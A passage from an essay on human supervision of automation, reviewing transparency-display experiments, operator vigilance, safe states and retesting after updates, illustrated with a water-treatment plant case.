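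Plum and Shi know of no established standard method for measuring awareness of driving modes, and recommend combining several measures. Their paper is an argument with no new data, so it does not show how often studies have drawn the wrong conclusion. But the remedy is cheap. At the water plant, the experimenter can ask each operator after the session which mode was active, what it meant and why they acted. Combining the answers with the behaviour shows what to fix:

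| | Acted correctly | Acted incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the mode** | The display probably worked | Look at workload, incentives and rules |
| **Wrong about the mode** | Another cue or luck saved the operator, so fix the display | Fix the display |

If an operator raises the dose only because the outlet reading has dropped, evaluators who record only behaviour would wrongly attribute that success to the mode label.

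### What experiments on transparency have found

The best-known review of transparency displays is the one by van de Merwe and colleagues. They searched the literature from 2000 to January 2021 and found 17 studies that met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. The results depended on what people had to do:

| Operator's job | Studies | Effect of more transparency on performance | Effect on workload |
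|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the system's proposals | 6 | Three studies found better decisions about when to accept or reject, and one found no effect. Response times were slower in one, faster in two and unchanged in one | None found |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly faster responses, better detection and more goals achieved, with one clear exception | Lower or unchanged in most, higher in one |
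| Only monitor | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed |

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload, and in one of these, people had more text to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is promising for judging proposals and for supervision. However, 12 of the studies used students or other people who did not do the job for a living, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The studies reported their statistics too unevenly for the reviewers to calculate an overall effect.

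The exception came from some of the most realistic research in the review. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. In the first two, the displays showed information about automatic activity next to the components it affected. Operators responded faster, detected more deviations and reported less workload. In the third, an automatic agent ran a whole plant start-up, and operators could follow it on separate displays. Awareness and workload did not change, but operators detected fewer deviations and checked less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

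This is a good reason to put information about an AI system on the screens operators already use. However, the third experiment also used a different kind of automation, so the evidence about placement is weaker than it may appear.

Transparency may also encourage people to check less. In another study in the review, airline pilots working as ground operators received suggested diversions from a flight-planning program. They did less to verify the plans when the program was more transparent. Less checking saves time if the plans are good, but it could also be a sign that the pilots trusted the program too much. The agent display in Grunde-McLaughlin's final study raises a similar concern, since people were more confident when they accepted wrong answers.

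Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, is more sceptical. She found 46 eligible experiments, but they differed so much in what they disclosed and to whom that few were comparable. Her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten that were, and did not show that transparency improves task performance on average, though ten varied experiments may be too few to detect a modest effect. She had also not yet checked for publication bias, which would tend to exaggerate the benefits. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with the help of a machine-learning model. She found no evidence that showing the model's rationale improved their performance, trust, reliance or workload.

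More favourable statements often rest on an analysis by Wickens that is hard to trace. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites "two extensive meta-analyses" for the benefits of transparency. One is the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, which did not pool any results. The other is "Wickens et al. 2022", which is a textbook in HFES's reference list. The underlying analysis may be the one that Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) later published as *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency to Enhance Models*. But Rajabiyazdi says that paper covers 81 studies, whereas the National Academies describe a review by Wickens and colleagues that covers 15. These could be two stages of one project or two separate analyses, so they can't yet be counted as independent confirmation of each other.

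Newer experiments have also produced conflicting results. In the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe studied how 11 ship's navigators work, developed a display for automatic collision avoidance with five navigators, and tested it with 34. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload, and van de Merwe recommends it.

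Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They had 24 US Army aviators perform four tasks at once in a simple simulator, while automation took over a task whenever a model predicted too much workload. They varied whether the display gave the automation's state and reasons, and whether the aviators were asked before the automation took a task. The table gives the effects as η², which ranges from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of the variation in scores due to each factor.

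| Outcome | Better option | η² |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Less transparent display | 0.35 |
| Comprehension and projection | Less transparent display | 0.29 |
| Comprehension across handovers | Asking first | 0.58 |
| Trust | Asking first | 0.34 |

The researchers had predicted that transparency would reduce workload and improve awareness. They now recommend leaving the extra information out by default and providing it at selected moments or on request.

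These aviators were already busy, and the transparent display gave them one more panel to read. Both this study and the third nuclear experiment suggest that transparency does harm when it competes with the main task for attention, so it is important to test a display at the workload its users will have. The night operator at the water plant, for example, has too little to do rather than too much. Neither study supports hiding the system's state altogether, since an operator needs some information about it to notice an analyser drifting.

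### Operators who are not looking

People tend to stop looking at automation that works well, and a display cannot inform someone who is not looking at it. This is the main objection to relying on displays, and most experiments are badly suited to answering it. The aviators in Vogl's experiment, for example, had slept an average of 7.6 hours the night before, and all said they were alert. We can learn little from them about whether operators still look at a display at 4 am in the tenth month of a job on which nothing has gone wrong.

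The proportion of operators who look at the display in time can have a large effect on a test result. Suppose 40 per cent look in time and half of those recognise the drift, so that overall detection is 20 per cent. If a better display helped 90 per cent of those who look in time to recognise the drift, detection would rise to 36 per cent. Getting 80 per cent of operators to look at the old display in time would raise it to 40 per cent, and doing both would raise it to 72 per cent. Alerts can bring operators back to the screen, but only for faults that the system can detect.

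*Ironies of artificial intelligence* recommends dividing the work so that people keep meaningful roles and their expertise. This advice fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that passive processing was the most likely cause of lost awareness. At the water plant, the operator could estimate the right dose every hour before the screen showed the system's figure. An operator who expected 2.0 mg/L and saw 1.7 would have a reason to suspect the analyser.

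Vogl's largest effect partly supports this reply, since aviators understood more when they had to agree to each handover. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of automation that moves tasks between people and machines as conditions change, found that such automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But reducing workload is not much help to someone who is bored. Operators could also start copying the previous figure out of habit when they make the hourly estimate, so the company should test it after several months of use.

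**Limiting what is automated.** *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) asks whether every system needs to be highly autonomous. Drawing on 12 articles, it argues that an overseer needs both the power to intervene and enough knowledge to understand the system. The water company could let the AI recommend doses and have the operator set them. This would keep the operator involved but save less labour than the company hoped, and approving recommendations can become as automatic as watching a screen.

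HFES wants designers to give the system a safe state to revert to and to avoid requiring operators to perform beyond human limits. It also wants developers to be liable for how their systems perform, because users often cannot know when an AI system is outside its limits. The company can find out how much it depends on operators to rescue the system by running the three failures in the simulator with nobody in the control room. Any failure that sends unsafe water to customers needs either an automatic safeguard or a very reliable operator, and 30 successful tests are not enough to show that an operator is that reliable.

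A second analyser that stops the supply when the two disagree is probably the best answer to the analyser drift, and cheaper than testing 299 operators. It would sometimes stop the supply unnecessarily, and it could also fail, so the display would have to show its status. This safeguard works because the plant has a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a ship that stops may be in danger, as the Viking Sky was. Where no safe state exists, or where designers cannot foresee the failure, people still have to notice the problem, and the case for keeping them active is much stronger.

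### Retesting after updates

A test result applies to the version the operators used. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* recommends verifying the effect of changes with human users before each deployment, and HFES calls for new training with every software update. A developer that releases an update every week cannot run a full test with 30 operators each time.

The company could instead match the test to the change. For every update, it would replay recorded readings through the new version, as described earlier for update notices, and run the three failures, since neither check needs operators present. If the new version behaves differently near its limits, changes mode under different conditions or words its notices differently, a few operators should repeat the relevant part of the test. They should include people who know the old version well, because their expectations are most likely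 to be out of date. The company should run the full test if it adds a mode, redesigns a screen or lengthens the period without supervision.

A small retest is likely to catch only serious problems. If an update causes 30 per cent of operators to miss the drift, the chance that at least one of five testers will miss it is 83 per cent. If it causes 10 per cent to miss it, the chance is only 41 per cent. The company should therefore keep the results from all retests of the same failure and look at them together. Five misses in 60 tests over a year could point to a problem that would not be clear from any single retest.
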